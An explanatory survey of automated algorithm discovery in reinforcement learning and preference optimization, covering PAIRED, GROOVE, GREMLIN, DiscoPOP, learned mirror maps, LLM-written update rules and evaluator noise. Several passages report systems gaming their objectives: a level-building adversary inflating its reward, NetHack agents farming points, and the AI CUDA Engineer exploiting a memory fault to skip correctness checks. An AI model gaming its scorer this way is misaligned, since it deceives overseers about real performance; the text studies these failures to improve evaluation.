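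The best achievable return is usually unknown. PAIRED estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main agent, the protagonist. The antagonist and the adversary that builds the levels both receive the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's as their reward. If faster solutions earn more, the adversary gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the levels have to become harder as the protagonist improves.

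PAIRED agents solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a maze in 18 percent, although nobody had programmed the adversary to build mazes. Agents trained against the return-minimizing adversary solved the labyrinth in 10 percent of trials and the maze in 0 percent, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

The gap between two agents is only a proxy for regret, and a level builder can increase it in unhelpful ways. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an attempt to use PAIRED for robot control, in which the adversary (the level builder) could change a joint's resistance while the robot was moving. The adversary appeared to distinguish the two agents, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This increased the adversary's reward, but training failed. The researchers did not fully establish how the adversary told the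 agents apart.

Other estimates of regret also have problems. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that the common estimates tracked the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Their alternative score favors levels the agent solves only some of the time. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) gives the score as p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The score is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90 percent of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves.

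*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that learning can stall even when regret is computed exactly. The adversary keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret, even if the agent can no longer reduce its regret there and could still improve on other levels.

### GROOVE

Jackson and colleagues applied environment design to the discovery of learning rules. Their method, GROOVE, keeps the form of LPG's update rule and changes which levels it is meta-trained on. Regret now measures a learning rule instead of a single agent's policy. Let V be the return of an agent at the end of its training on a level. The exact regret would compare the learned rule with the best possible rule for that level, which is unknown. GROOVE uses a hand-designed reference algorithm, A2C, in its place:

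algorithmic regret = V(A2C) − V(learned rule)

The first term doesn't depend on the meta-parameters, so on a given level, improving the learned rule's return reduces algorithmic regret by the same amount. A2C therefore influences the learned rule only through the choice of levels.

Each measurement of algorithmic regret requires a full training run, so training an adversary to build levels would take far too many runs. GROOVE instead generates levels at random and uses a level curator to keep the useful ones. The curator uses prioritized level replay, an existing method that *PACE* (2026) describes as drawing stored levels with probability proportional to their score.

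In GROOVE's main setup, 512 agents train in parallel, each on its own level. After every five updates to the agents, the outer loop uses the meta-gradient to adjust the learned rule. When an agent finishes training, GROOVE calculates the level's algorithmic regret and updates the curator's store, which holds up to 4,000 levels. A new agent then starts on either a stored level or a new random one, with equal probability. Discovery took three hours on one GPU.

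Suppose the curator has three levels, with these invented returns:

| Level | A2C | Learned rule | Algorithmic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Room with a walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curator prioritizes the maze, where an agent learns much more with A2C than with the current learned rule. An adversary that minimized return would choose the walled-off goal, where there is nothing to learn. If the learned rule improves to 0.68 on the maze, the regret there falls to 0.02, and the curator prioritizes the open room instead.

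Suppose the third room has a hidden path to the goal that neither algorithm finds. Its algorithmic regret is still zero, although an ideal agent could score close to 1. Algorithmic regret therefore can't be used to tell an impossible level from one that is too hard for A2C. A level where the learned rule beats A2C has negative regret, so the curator gives it low priority too, even if the rule could still improve a lot there.

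### Results and ablations

Jackson and colleagues first tested whether algorithmic regret picks out useful levels. They ranked 10,000 grid worlds by the algorithmic regret of an LPG rule that had finished meta-training, then meta-trained a new rule on the highest-ranked ones. The new rule did better on MinAtar than a rule trained on the same number of random levels. The difference shrank for larger sets, which had to include levels with lower regret.

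GROOVE mainly improved the weakest results. On unseen grid worlds, LPG earned less than 75 percent of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE did, while the two did about equally well on the easier half of the levels. On Atari, GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 games and LPG on 17, with one tie. Both rules had the same form and were learned only on grid worlds, so this is good evidence that the choice of levels matters. But both remained well behind the best hand-designed algorithms. On four ProcGen games, GROOVE did better on two and LPG on one, with no difference on the fourth.

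In grid worlds, software can calculate the best possible return exactly, so Jackson and colleagues could also select levels by how far the agent's return fell short of it. Somewhat unexpectedly, this worked significantly worse than algorithmic regret on all four MinAtar games. They suggest that this score ignores how long an agent needs to learn optimal play, so it favors artificially difficult levels, like the room with the hidden path. A2C's limitations may therefore help the curator by excluding such levels. Two scores from earlier work on environment design significantly beat random selection on only one game.

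The choice of reference algorithm also mattered. A2C gave better results than PPO on every MinAtar game, and both beat a random or an expert reference. Jackson and colleagues point out that LPG can represent A2C's update but not PPO's, so LPG should also be able to learn a level that A2C can learn. A2C's advantage may not hold for rules of another form, such as DiscoRL. GROOVE was also meta-trained only on grid worlds, because more complex environments would have taken too much compute. Goldie and colleagues tested a similar transfer from grid worlds to robots and other tasks, but left it out of their main comparison because they doubted that they could draw useful conclusions from such a large jump.

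### Random neural networks as games

GROOVE selects from environments that people designed, at least in outline. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested whether randomly generated neural networks could provide the environments instead, using a smaller version of DiscoRL's discovery process. A related project, *DiscoGen* (2026), generates whole algorithm-discovery tasks.

In a GREMLIN game, the situation is a list of 32 numbers. The agent picks one of four actions, and a random network calculates the next 32 numbers. Every episode lasts 128 steps. The reward at each step is

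r = −½ · (1 if the action differs from the anchor's, otherwise 0) + ½ · f(next situation)

The anchor is a second random network that prescribes an action for every situation. The function f, a third random network, rates the next situation between −1 and 1. An agent can sometimes gain by ignoring the anchor to reach situations with better ratings.

Many random games would teach an agent little, so Gaspard screened them with Double DQN. A game passed if two separately trained agents clearly outperformed both constant actions and a repeating sequence of actions. Gaspard chose sixteen of the first 48 games to pass: the eight where learning helped most, four where the agents also beat the anchor, and four others at random. These games stayed the same throughout discovery, unlike GROOVE's store of levels.

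Discovery took 224.8 million steps and about 616 GPU-hours, whereas Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps to reach its best reported version. Gaspard then froze the discovered rule and used it to train new agents on 26 games: the 16 from discovery, four unseen random games and six human-designed ones. The trained rule had a higher average return than its untrained version on all 26.

This shows that the random games taught the rule something, but the untrained rule was easy to beat. On the generated games, its agents did almost no better than agents choosing actions at random. DQN is a more demanding comparison. On the four unseen random games, the trained rule closed 96 percent of the gap between random play and DQN on average, and it beat DQN on one of them. On the human-designed games, it stayed below DQN on all six and below Disco103 on five. Three of these games show how much the results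 varied. Each number is the average final return of five agents:

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LunarLander* | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| *Breakout* | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| *Space Invaders* | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |

The average for *Space Invaders* combines two distinct groups of scores. Three GREMLIN agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule.

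Gaspard ran discovery only once, so the experiment can't show how reliably the method works. The agents were also small networks, and on Atari games they received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen image. Disco103 beat DQN on two Atari games under the same conditions, so small agents alone don't explain why GREMLIN lost to DQN. The cause could be too little variety in the random games, too little meta-training, or both. The screening may also have favored DQN on the generated games by selecting ones that a closely related algorithm had learned well.

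In *Acrobot*, a human-designed game, an agent has to build up momentum before it can swing to its goal. After 500,000 steps, GREMLIN's agents almost never succeeded, whereas DQN had nearly reached its final performance. By 4 million steps, four of the five GREMLIN agents had learned to reach the goal. This slow learning suggests a gap in the random games, which give a reward at every step and so may contain few problems that require planning far ahead.

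### What stays fixed

Automated selection still chooses from a space of levels that people define. As *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains, unsupervised environment design needs a task space, though not a list of target tasks. GROOVE's grid worlds vary in size, walls, episode length and objects. The curator can find a rare and difficult maze among them, but it can't add a second player or a camera view. GREMLIN's games are far stranger, but they all have four actions and the same reward formula.

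People also choose the algorithm that decides which levels are worth learning. In GROOVE this is A2C, and in GREMLIN it is the Double DQN used for screening. Neither changes as the learned rule improves, so once a rule outperforms its reference algorithm, that algorithm no longer provides useful guidance.

Finally, both methods accept the reward inside each level as the measure of success, even when it differs from the real goal. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, the goal is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that researchers usually train them on the game score instead. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters for points. If GROOVE used this score, a level would have high algorithmic regret when A2C learned to collect points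 this way and the learned rule did not. The curator would then select that level more often, and the outer loop would adjust the rule until its agents also stayed near the top.

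## Training objectives written by language models

Helpfulness has no built-in score like a game's, so developers often train language models on comparisons. A rater marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and preference optimization trains the model on many such pairs. The loss can be a single line of code, so a language model can propose new losses for training other language models. Similar methods have since produced whole reinforcement-learning algorithms.

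### Direct preference optimization

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. First, a reward model learns to give each answer a number r, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer w to answer l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two models.

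Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two stages. It shares its initials with Discovered Policy Optimisation but is a different method. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) the same probability for the reference model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a known form, in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

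r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Both answers have the same prompt, so the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference is βρ, where

ρ = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice:

−log σ(βρ) = log(1 + e^(−βρ))

Suppose the reference model assigns the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48, and after some training the model assigns both −49. Then ρ = 1 − (−1) = 2. With β = 0.05, the loss is 0.644, down from 0.693 at the start, when the two models are identical and ρ is zero. Because ρ measures change from the reference model, it can be positive even when the trained model assigns both answers the same probability.

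Other hand-designed methods apply different functions to βρ. IPO uses (βρ − 1)², and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − βρ), which stops affecting training once βρ reaches 1. An outer loop can therefore keep βρ and search for a better function.

### The search behind DiscoPOP

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 for this search. The prompt contained code for several established losses, along with their scores. GPT-4 replied with code for a new loss that took the four log-probabilities in ρ and returned a number. Automatic tests checked, for example, that the output had the right shape. If the code failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.

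Each loss that passed the tests replaced DPO in the last stage of training a model with 7 billion parameters, with all other settings unchanged. The trained model then answered questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades, and the score went into the prompt for the next proposal. Training the model was the inner loop, and its MT-Bench score was the meta-objective. The search evaluated about 100 losses.

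A smaller trial used the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each proposed loss trained a ResNet-18 network for five passes through the data, and GPT-4 received the validation accuracy. GPT-4 first proposed label smoothing, then tuned the amount, tried a version of squared error and combined the two, which raised accuracy again. The best three losses also worked with other architectures and in runs of 100 passes. Their components were familiar, but GPT-4 used the earlier scores to choose what to tune and combine.

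Many of the best preference losses were blends too. One averages the DPO loss with an exponential loss, e^(−βρ). Another halves the DPO loss for pairs where ρ is negative. Lu and colleagues singled out a loss they named DiscoPOP for its consistent results on other tasks and its unusual shape, although it did not have the highest score in the search.

### A loss that rises before it falls

DiscoPOP also blends the DPO loss with the exponential loss, but the proportions depend on βρ:

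(1 − σ(βρ/τ)) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) · e^(−βρ), with τ = 0.05

When βρ is clearly negative, nearly all the weight is on the DPO loss, and when it is clearly positive, nearly all the weight is on the exponential loss. Each of these losses falls as βρ grows, but the exponential one is always higher. Near zero, the blend moves from the lower curve to the higher one faster than either curve falls, so the total rises. Putting numbers into the two formulas (this is arithmetic, not a result from the paper) gives:

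| βρ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −0.12 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 0.07 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 0.24 | 0.580 | 0.785 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

The DiscoPOP loss has a dip near −0.12 and a peak near 0.07. Training begins at zero, where the slope is about +0.78, so gradient descent first pushes the model toward the rejected answer. Lu and colleagues refer to "negative gradients" at this point, probably meaning the direction of the update. They suggest that the loss's unusual shape might help by adding randomness or by changing what the model learns first.

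The search used β = 0.05 throughout, which puts the dip at ρ ≈ −2.4. The loss doesn't fall below the bottom of the dip until ρ reaches about 4.8. A smaller β stretches the curve. At β = 0.01, the dip is at ρ ≈ −12 and the peak at ρ ≈ 7, so a pair in the dip has to move five times as far to get over the peak.

Lu and colleagues saw failures at such settings when they trained the small language model GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. With β = 0.01, the model kept writing mostly negative ones. They think training was stuck in the dip, where the model has moved toward the rejected answers. With β at 2.5 or 5, the loss spiked and the model then stopped producing valid numbers. They suspect the gradient near the peak was too large and suggest limiting its size. At β values from 0.025 to 0.1, DiscoPOP earned more reward than DPO while staying closer to the reference model. In addition to its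 usual role of setting the strength of the penalty, β in DiscoPOP determines how far the model must move to get past the peak.

### Learned mirror maps

The logarithms in ρ come from using KL divergence as the penalty. A convex function called a mirror map can define a different measure of distance between policies, which replaces log π(y) with another increasing function of π(y). Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, used small neural networks for this function and for others in the loss, and trained the networks with evolution strategies. Each outer step trained an agent with each of 256 variants of the loss and scored the variant by that agent's true reward.

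To keep these runs cheap, they used a robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator instead of a language model. A four-legged robot that could already walk had to learn to walk without using one leg, from 1,280 pairs of recorded runs. The original robot earned 1,700 on the new task, and the robot that supplied the good examples earned 3,900. Some datasets had a share of their preference labels flipped, and one mixed good and bad runs at random, so that some pairs compared two runs of similar quality. The last column shows a single loss, learned on the data with 30 percent of labels flipped:

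| Dataset | DPO | Best existing method | Learned loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,528 | 3,683 | 3,931 |
| Mixed quality | 2,766 | 3,117 | 3,244 |
| 10 percent flipped | 3,082 | 3,162 | 3,834 |
| 30 percent flipped | 1,519 | 2,049 | 3,417 |

Alfano and colleagues tuned the existing methods separately for each dataset but kept the learned loss's settings fixed, so its lead is not due to extra tuning. However, the true reward gave the outer loop information that the flipped labels lacked. When the agent disagrees with a label, most hand-designed losses make their largest updates, but the learned loss only imitates the preferred run. It pushes the two runs apart more strongly once the agent favors the preferred one. This makes sense when many of the labels that contradict the agent are wrong.

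The learned losses did not transfer well to language models. The least restricted losses performed poorly, and the more restricted ones were mostly a rediscovery of an existing method, CPO, and performed like it. Alfano and colleagues suspect overfitting to the robot task. The learned functions had also been trained only on log-probabilities from −14 to −8 and were irregular outside that range.

They had more success with a loss they wrote by hand after studying the learned ones. It first trains the model to imitate preferred answers, then gradually switches to comparing pairs, and it continues to train the model on a pair even when the preferred answer is already more likely. In three combinations of model and dataset, one version of this loss had the highest win rate against GPT-4's answers, with another language model as the judge. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 1.5 to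 8.8 percentage points. After a correction for answer length, DPO was ahead in one of the three.

The robot experiments were a poor guide to the timing of the switch, however. Of the three schedules tested, the one that worked best on the robot gave the lowest win rate in every combination of language model and dataset, and the one that worked worst gave the highest. The general lesson about continuing to push may have transferred, but the schedule still had to be tuned on the real task.

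Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond KL Divergence*, tested whether evolving a mirror map is worthwhile at all. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and the update favored those with above-average rewards. Yuan and colleagues compared the usual KL penalty with a hand-designed alternative based on squared differences in probability, a mirror map with random initial weights, and an evolved one. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

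| Penalty | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 81.2 | 59.8 |
| Squared differences | 86.7 | 60.2 |
| Randomly initialized mirror map | 85.1 | 60.1 |
| Evolved mirror map | 85.5 | 60.8 |

Evolution required 180 training runs and improved on the random map's results by less than a point. The gains are about as large as the variation among the three training runs behind each result. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a random map is enough for most uses. However, the evolved map gave shorter programs and more consistent accuracy on MBPP, although three runs are few for measuring consistency. On HumanEval, an unseen set of programming problems, it scored 60.7 percent, above the random map's 59.5 but below KL's 62.1.

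The success of a random map also makes it less clear what caused the improvement over KL. Yuan and colleagues multiplied the mirror-map penalties by 0.0001 and the KL penalty by 0.01. The penalties have different natural scales, so these coefficients aren't directly comparable, but a weaker penalty could explain part of the gain on mathematics.

### Whole update rules as code

A preference loss fits in one line, but a reinforcement-learning update rule may need its own networks and stored data. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* used GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to write complete update rules. It excluded value bootstrapping and actor-critic methods from the search to encourage unusual ideas. Evaluating each candidate took 25 training runs, with five random seeds on each of five tasks. A generation of candidates took about 30 hours on four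 graphics processors.

The final comparison used two rules written by GPT-5.2, because those from Claude scored much lower. Both rules learn a model of the environment and plan a few steps ahead. One then trains the policy to copy the plans, and the other improves the policy by differentiating through predicted trajectories. Results were mixed on ten tasks, five of them unseen during the search. On two of the unseen tasks, the rule that copies plans scored 248 on *Swimmer*, where PPO scored 95, but only 1,604 on *Walker2d*, where PPO scored 3,163 and SAC, a hand-designed algorithm for continuous control, scored 4,595.

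These scores come from the peak of each training run, after the researchers had further tuned the evolved rules. Performance often fell before training ended, so the final agents could be considerably worse. The researchers describe the rules as new combinations of known mechanisms. Adding a value estimate to one rule lowered its best scores but made them more consistent, so the ban on bootstrapping had excluded a useful mechanism.

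*RLDiscover* makes smaller changes to algorithms that already work. It divides PPO, DQN or SAC into five parts, such as the value target and the exploration bonus. A language model first edits one part at a time and later several together. Each search starts by training 240 candidates for 50,000 steps. The better ones train for 200,000 steps, and five finalists train for a million steps with three seeds. For SAC, the search took about 87 GPU-hours, while training every candidate fully would have taken an estimated 1,330.

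The evolved programs had a higher average return than their starting programs on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 40 percent for SAC, 84 percent for PPO and 32 percent for DQN. But some starting programs were weak. On the robot task *HalfCheetah*, evolution raised SAC's return from 5,094 to 9,054, while an open-source version of SAC reached 11,002 without evolution. When the search started from stronger open-source programs on nine tasks, the median gain was only 2.6 percent. Six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined variation between training runs.

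The largest improvements were unreliable. On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the average return rose from 6.8 to 964.7. But in one set of three runs with the evolved program, only one run succeeded, with returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

There is better evidence for one change, which appeared in 16 of the 17 best SAC programs. They replaced squared error in the value estimate with a loss that responds less strongly to large errors. To test transfer, the researchers ran each of four evolved programs on eight other tasks. Three beat the baseline on six or seven tasks. The fourth beat it on only two, and it relied on fixed step counts where a more general program would use the fraction of training completed.

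### Solving games with hidden information

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to games with hidden information, such as poker. It uses AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code with language models, to improve counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). CFR plays against itself and tracks each action's regret, or how much better the player would have done by choosing it. Actions with more positive regret become more likely, and the final strategy is an average over many rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the code that accumulates regret, turns it into a strategy and averages the strategies.

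The meta-objective was exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best response to the others' strategies. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. AlphaEvolve scored candidates on four small games, and Li and colleagues tested the best one on 14 more. Compared with seven established versions of CFR, it had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three on the rest.

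Li and colleagues then removed the algorithm's parts one at a time. One part adjusted the algorithm to how much regrets were fluctuating. Without it, exploitability was typically about seven times higher on the training games but only 7 percent higher on the test games, so this part was mostly overfitted to the training games. Another part excluded the first 500 rounds from the average, and removing it made exploitability on the test games about a hundred times higher. All training and test runs lasted 1,000 rounds, so the results don't show whether excluding the first 500 would suit a longer run.

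The researchers kept the three most important parts and simplified the rest by hand. The simplified algorithm was about six times as exploitable as AlphaEvolve's version on the training games but about 24 percent less exploitable on the test games. The 24 percent figure may overstate its advantage on new games, because the researchers could see the test results when deciding which parts mattered.

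AlphaEvolve also improved PSRO, a method that builds a collection of strategies by repeatedly adding the best response to a mixture of them. The evolved version chose the mixture in a complicated way, and a simpler rule again did slightly better on the test games. Li and colleagues report only one evolutionary run for each algorithm, so another run might produce an algorithm with different parts. They see the language model as a source of proposals that people still need to test and simplify.

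### Rewards for a single task

In Eureka (Ma et al., 2024), a language model writes a reward function for one task. An existing reinforcement-learning algorithm trains an agent on this reward, and a fitness score set by people determines which reward functions to keep. If the task is to make a robot run, the fitness score could be the distance covered, while the generated reward might also give points for balance and smooth movement.

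A preference loss such as DiscoPOP can train a model on any set of comparisons, and the raters' labels still indicate which answers are better. In Eureka, the reward code itself defines what the agent should pursue during training. If the code rewards something people don't want, the agent will learn to do it, and the outer loop will reject the code only if that behavior lowers the fitness score.

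## The automated evaluator as the fixed target

When a language model can write any loss that runs, the form of the loss hardly limits what training will favor. Designers express their intentions mainly through the evaluator, which is the program, benchmark or judge model that scores the candidates. In the search that produced DiscoPOP, the evaluator was MT-Bench, and the search could not change its questions or its grader. The search favors any loss that scores well, whether the loss trains better models or the score is wrong.

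### Selection on noise

When a search keeps the highest of many scores, that score tends to be too high, even if the evaluator is unbiased. Suppose a search produces 100 loss functions, and each trains a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent. If each model is tested on 400 questions, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.7 · 0.3/400), or about 2.3 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the winning model will score about 75.7 percent. Its expected score on 400 new questions is still 70 percent.

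The error grows with the number of candidates searched. The expected winning score is 73.5 percent with 10 candidates and 77.4 percent with 1,000, even though all the candidates are equally good.

Real candidates do differ in quality. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the highest scorer among 100 will be about 8.1 points above the average. On average, half of that lead will be real, so choosing the winner is still worthwhile even though its score overstates the gain.

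Testing the winner on new questions gives an unbiased score, because the search did not use those questions to choose it. But the winner may also have had a lucky training run, so researchers have to train new models with the same loss to find out whether the loss itself is good.

### Errors that repeat

Repeating the measurement doesn't help with errors that recur every time. For example, the evaluator's tasks may be too narrow. Learned losses outperformed cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but did worse than it on CIFAR-100, which testing on more CIFAR-10 images would not have revealed.

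A judge model may have a consistent bias, such as rating long answers more highly. New tasks don't remove the bias if the same judge grades the answers, so researchers need to compare its grades with those from people or a different judge.

The scoring code may also have a fault that gives credit for something other than the task. Every new run and question passes through the same code, so someone has to examine the code or the winning candidates to find the fault. NIST, the US standards institute, advises that scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming.

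### DiscoPOP's scores

MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and its scores run from 0 to 10. After the search, Lu and colleagues listed seven discovered losses that had scored above direct preference optimization (DPO). They then tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compares two answers to the same instruction. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which it picks the trained model's answer. They compared the trained models with GPT-4 and with the model they were trained from.

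| Loss | MT-Bench | Win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 | 78.72 |
| DPO, second model | 7.810 | 11.99 | 75.75 |
| KTO (hand-designed) | 7.603 | 12.57 | 78.81 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 72.06 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11 | 76.34 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 81.10 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 | 79.32 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 | 71.75 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 79.27 |
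| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 | 68.27 |

DBAQL scored highest on MT-Bench but below DPO on AlpacaEval. Its win rate against GPT-4 was only about half a point lower than DPO's, which is less than the standard error of either win rate. Its win rate against the starting model was 6.7 points lower, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, and was also lower than the second DPO model's. KTO had the lowest MT-Bench score in the table but did slightly better than the first DPO model in both AlpacaEval comparisons.

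The two DPO models give an idea of the noise in MT-Bench scores. One is the official Hugging Face release, and Lu and colleagues trained the other. They use the same loss, but their scores differ by 0.078, nearly as much as DBAQL's lead of 0.090 over the better one. That gap suggests a standard deviation of about 0.055. If 100 losses were all exactly as good as DPO, the best score among them would then be about 0.14 above DPO's true score. This is a crude estimate from one pair of models, and many of the roughly 100 candidates were probably worse than DPO. But noise could plausibly account for DBAQL's whole lead.

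DiscoPOP was sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues singled it out after seeing the further tests, so those tests became part of the selection. Picking the best of seven equally good losses inflates the winner's score by about 1.35 standard errors, or 1.4 points in the comparison with GPT-4. DiscoPOP led DPO by 2.0 points in that comparison, and the bias is probably smaller than 1.4 points because PADLL and AQFL scored higher and the choice did not depend on this comparison alone. On summaries of forum posts, DiscoPOP won 87.6 percent of comparisons with summaries that people had preferred, and DPO won 88.3 percent, a difference within the error.

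GPT-4 proposed the losses and graded MT-Bench, and GPT-4 models judged both AlpacaEval and the summaries. Agreement between these tests is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between tests with independent judges. A judge's preference about answer length, for example, can change the results substantially. AlpacaEval can estimate the win rate without the influence of length, and this correction lowered DPO's win rate on summaries from 88.3 to 82.8 percent and that of SLiC, another hand-designed loss, from 83.0 to 63.4 percent.

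Length-corrected AlpacaEval scores have a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, which is a reason to take the judge seriously. But a high correlation across many different models is weaker evidence that the judge can measure small differences between models that share a starting point. The film-review experiment gives DiscoPOP more independent support because a separate sentiment classifier scored the reviews, although the experiment used only GPT-2, a small model.

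A different evaluator might have ruled out DiscoPOP. Lu and colleagues also trained models with four of the losses and measured how accurately each model distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones in evaluation data. The model trained with DiscoPOP was the least accurate, behind those trained with DPO, SLiC and PADLL.

### Hidden datasets in DiscoGen

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a task generator that separates meta-training data from meta-test data. Each task gives an agent, a language model that can read files and run code, a machine-learning program with some parts missing. The agent might have to write the loss and the network, while the optimizer and training loop stay fixed. It can try its code on the meta-training datasets as it works. DiscoGen creates the meta-test program only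 after the agent has finished, and overwrites any changes to the fixed files, so editing the evaluation doesn't help.

DiscoBench is a fixed selection of these tasks for comparing agents. Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight language models on it, with three attempts per task. Between 55.2 and 71.3 percent of attempts produced a valid solution when one part was missing, compared with 17.8 to 40.5 percent when every part was missing. Many failures were syntax errors, but some programs worked only on the meta-training datasets, for instance because the agent had hard-coded the size of the data.

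Goldie and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess, to compare the agents' algorithms with standard implementations. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

| Algorithms from | Meta-training | Meta-test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard implementations | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

The standard algorithms' lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, the best agent, grew from 98 points on the datasets the agents could see to 146 on the hidden ones. Goldie and colleagues read this as a sign of meta-overfitting, but the evidence is weak. The confidence intervals for the standard algorithms' two ratings overlap, and GPT-OSS improved by more than the standard algorithms did. On tasks with every part missing, the standard algorithms' rating fell from 1443 to 1388. Stronger models might also do better than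 these three, which Goldie and colleagues chose partly for cost.

A second experiment added an outer loop around the search, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the DeepSeek agent's instructions 30 times to improve its results on the meta-test datasets. In one version, all 30 revisions used the same task, and in others they drew on 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. Goldie and colleagues then evaluated the resulting agents on DiscoBench, including on tasks from some fields of machine learning that were not used in the tuning.

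| Tasks used for tuning | Meta-training, familiar fields | Meta-test, familiar fields | Meta-test, new fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

On the hidden datasets in familiar fields, the rating rose from 965 with 1 task to 1,067 with 30, with most of the gain coming between 10 and 30 tasks. In new fields, it rose only 41 points, and the confidence intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap. The instructions tuned on 1 task focused too much on that task's details, while those tuned on 30 gave more general research advice.

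Judging the agents on the meta-training datasets would have led to the wrong choice. The instructions tuned on five tasks had the highest rating there but came third of four on the hidden datasets in familiar fields.

Tuning optimized the meta-test score, so that score could no longer serve as an independent check. DiscoBench provided one, and Goldie and colleagues advise against optimizing agents on it. Each additional loop that selects on a score needs another test outside that loop.

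### When a search exploits the scorer

A faulty scorer can give a useless candidate an excellent score. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and evolve kernels, the small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The search had the same structure as a search for a loss, although a kernel is not a learning rule. The system proposed programs, tested whether their results were correct and favored the fastest.

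Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer achieved speedups of 10 to 100 times over existing code. Import AI (2025) recounts that an outside reader then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this let it avoid the check for correct results. According to a 24 February update in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company acknowledged the problem after outside tests failed to confirm the speedups.

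In a revised paper published in September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their updated system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. The average speedup was 3.13 times on all tasks, but 1.49 times after they excluded the flawed ones. Some kernels had reached false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

These later errors came largely from the design of the tasks. Some tasks contained redundant operations that a kernel could skip. Others had correct results so close to zero, or so similar from one input to the next, that the check could accept a wrong kernel. In some, the baseline code was needlessly slow. Even a perfectly secure scoring program would have rewarded kernels that exploited these flaws.

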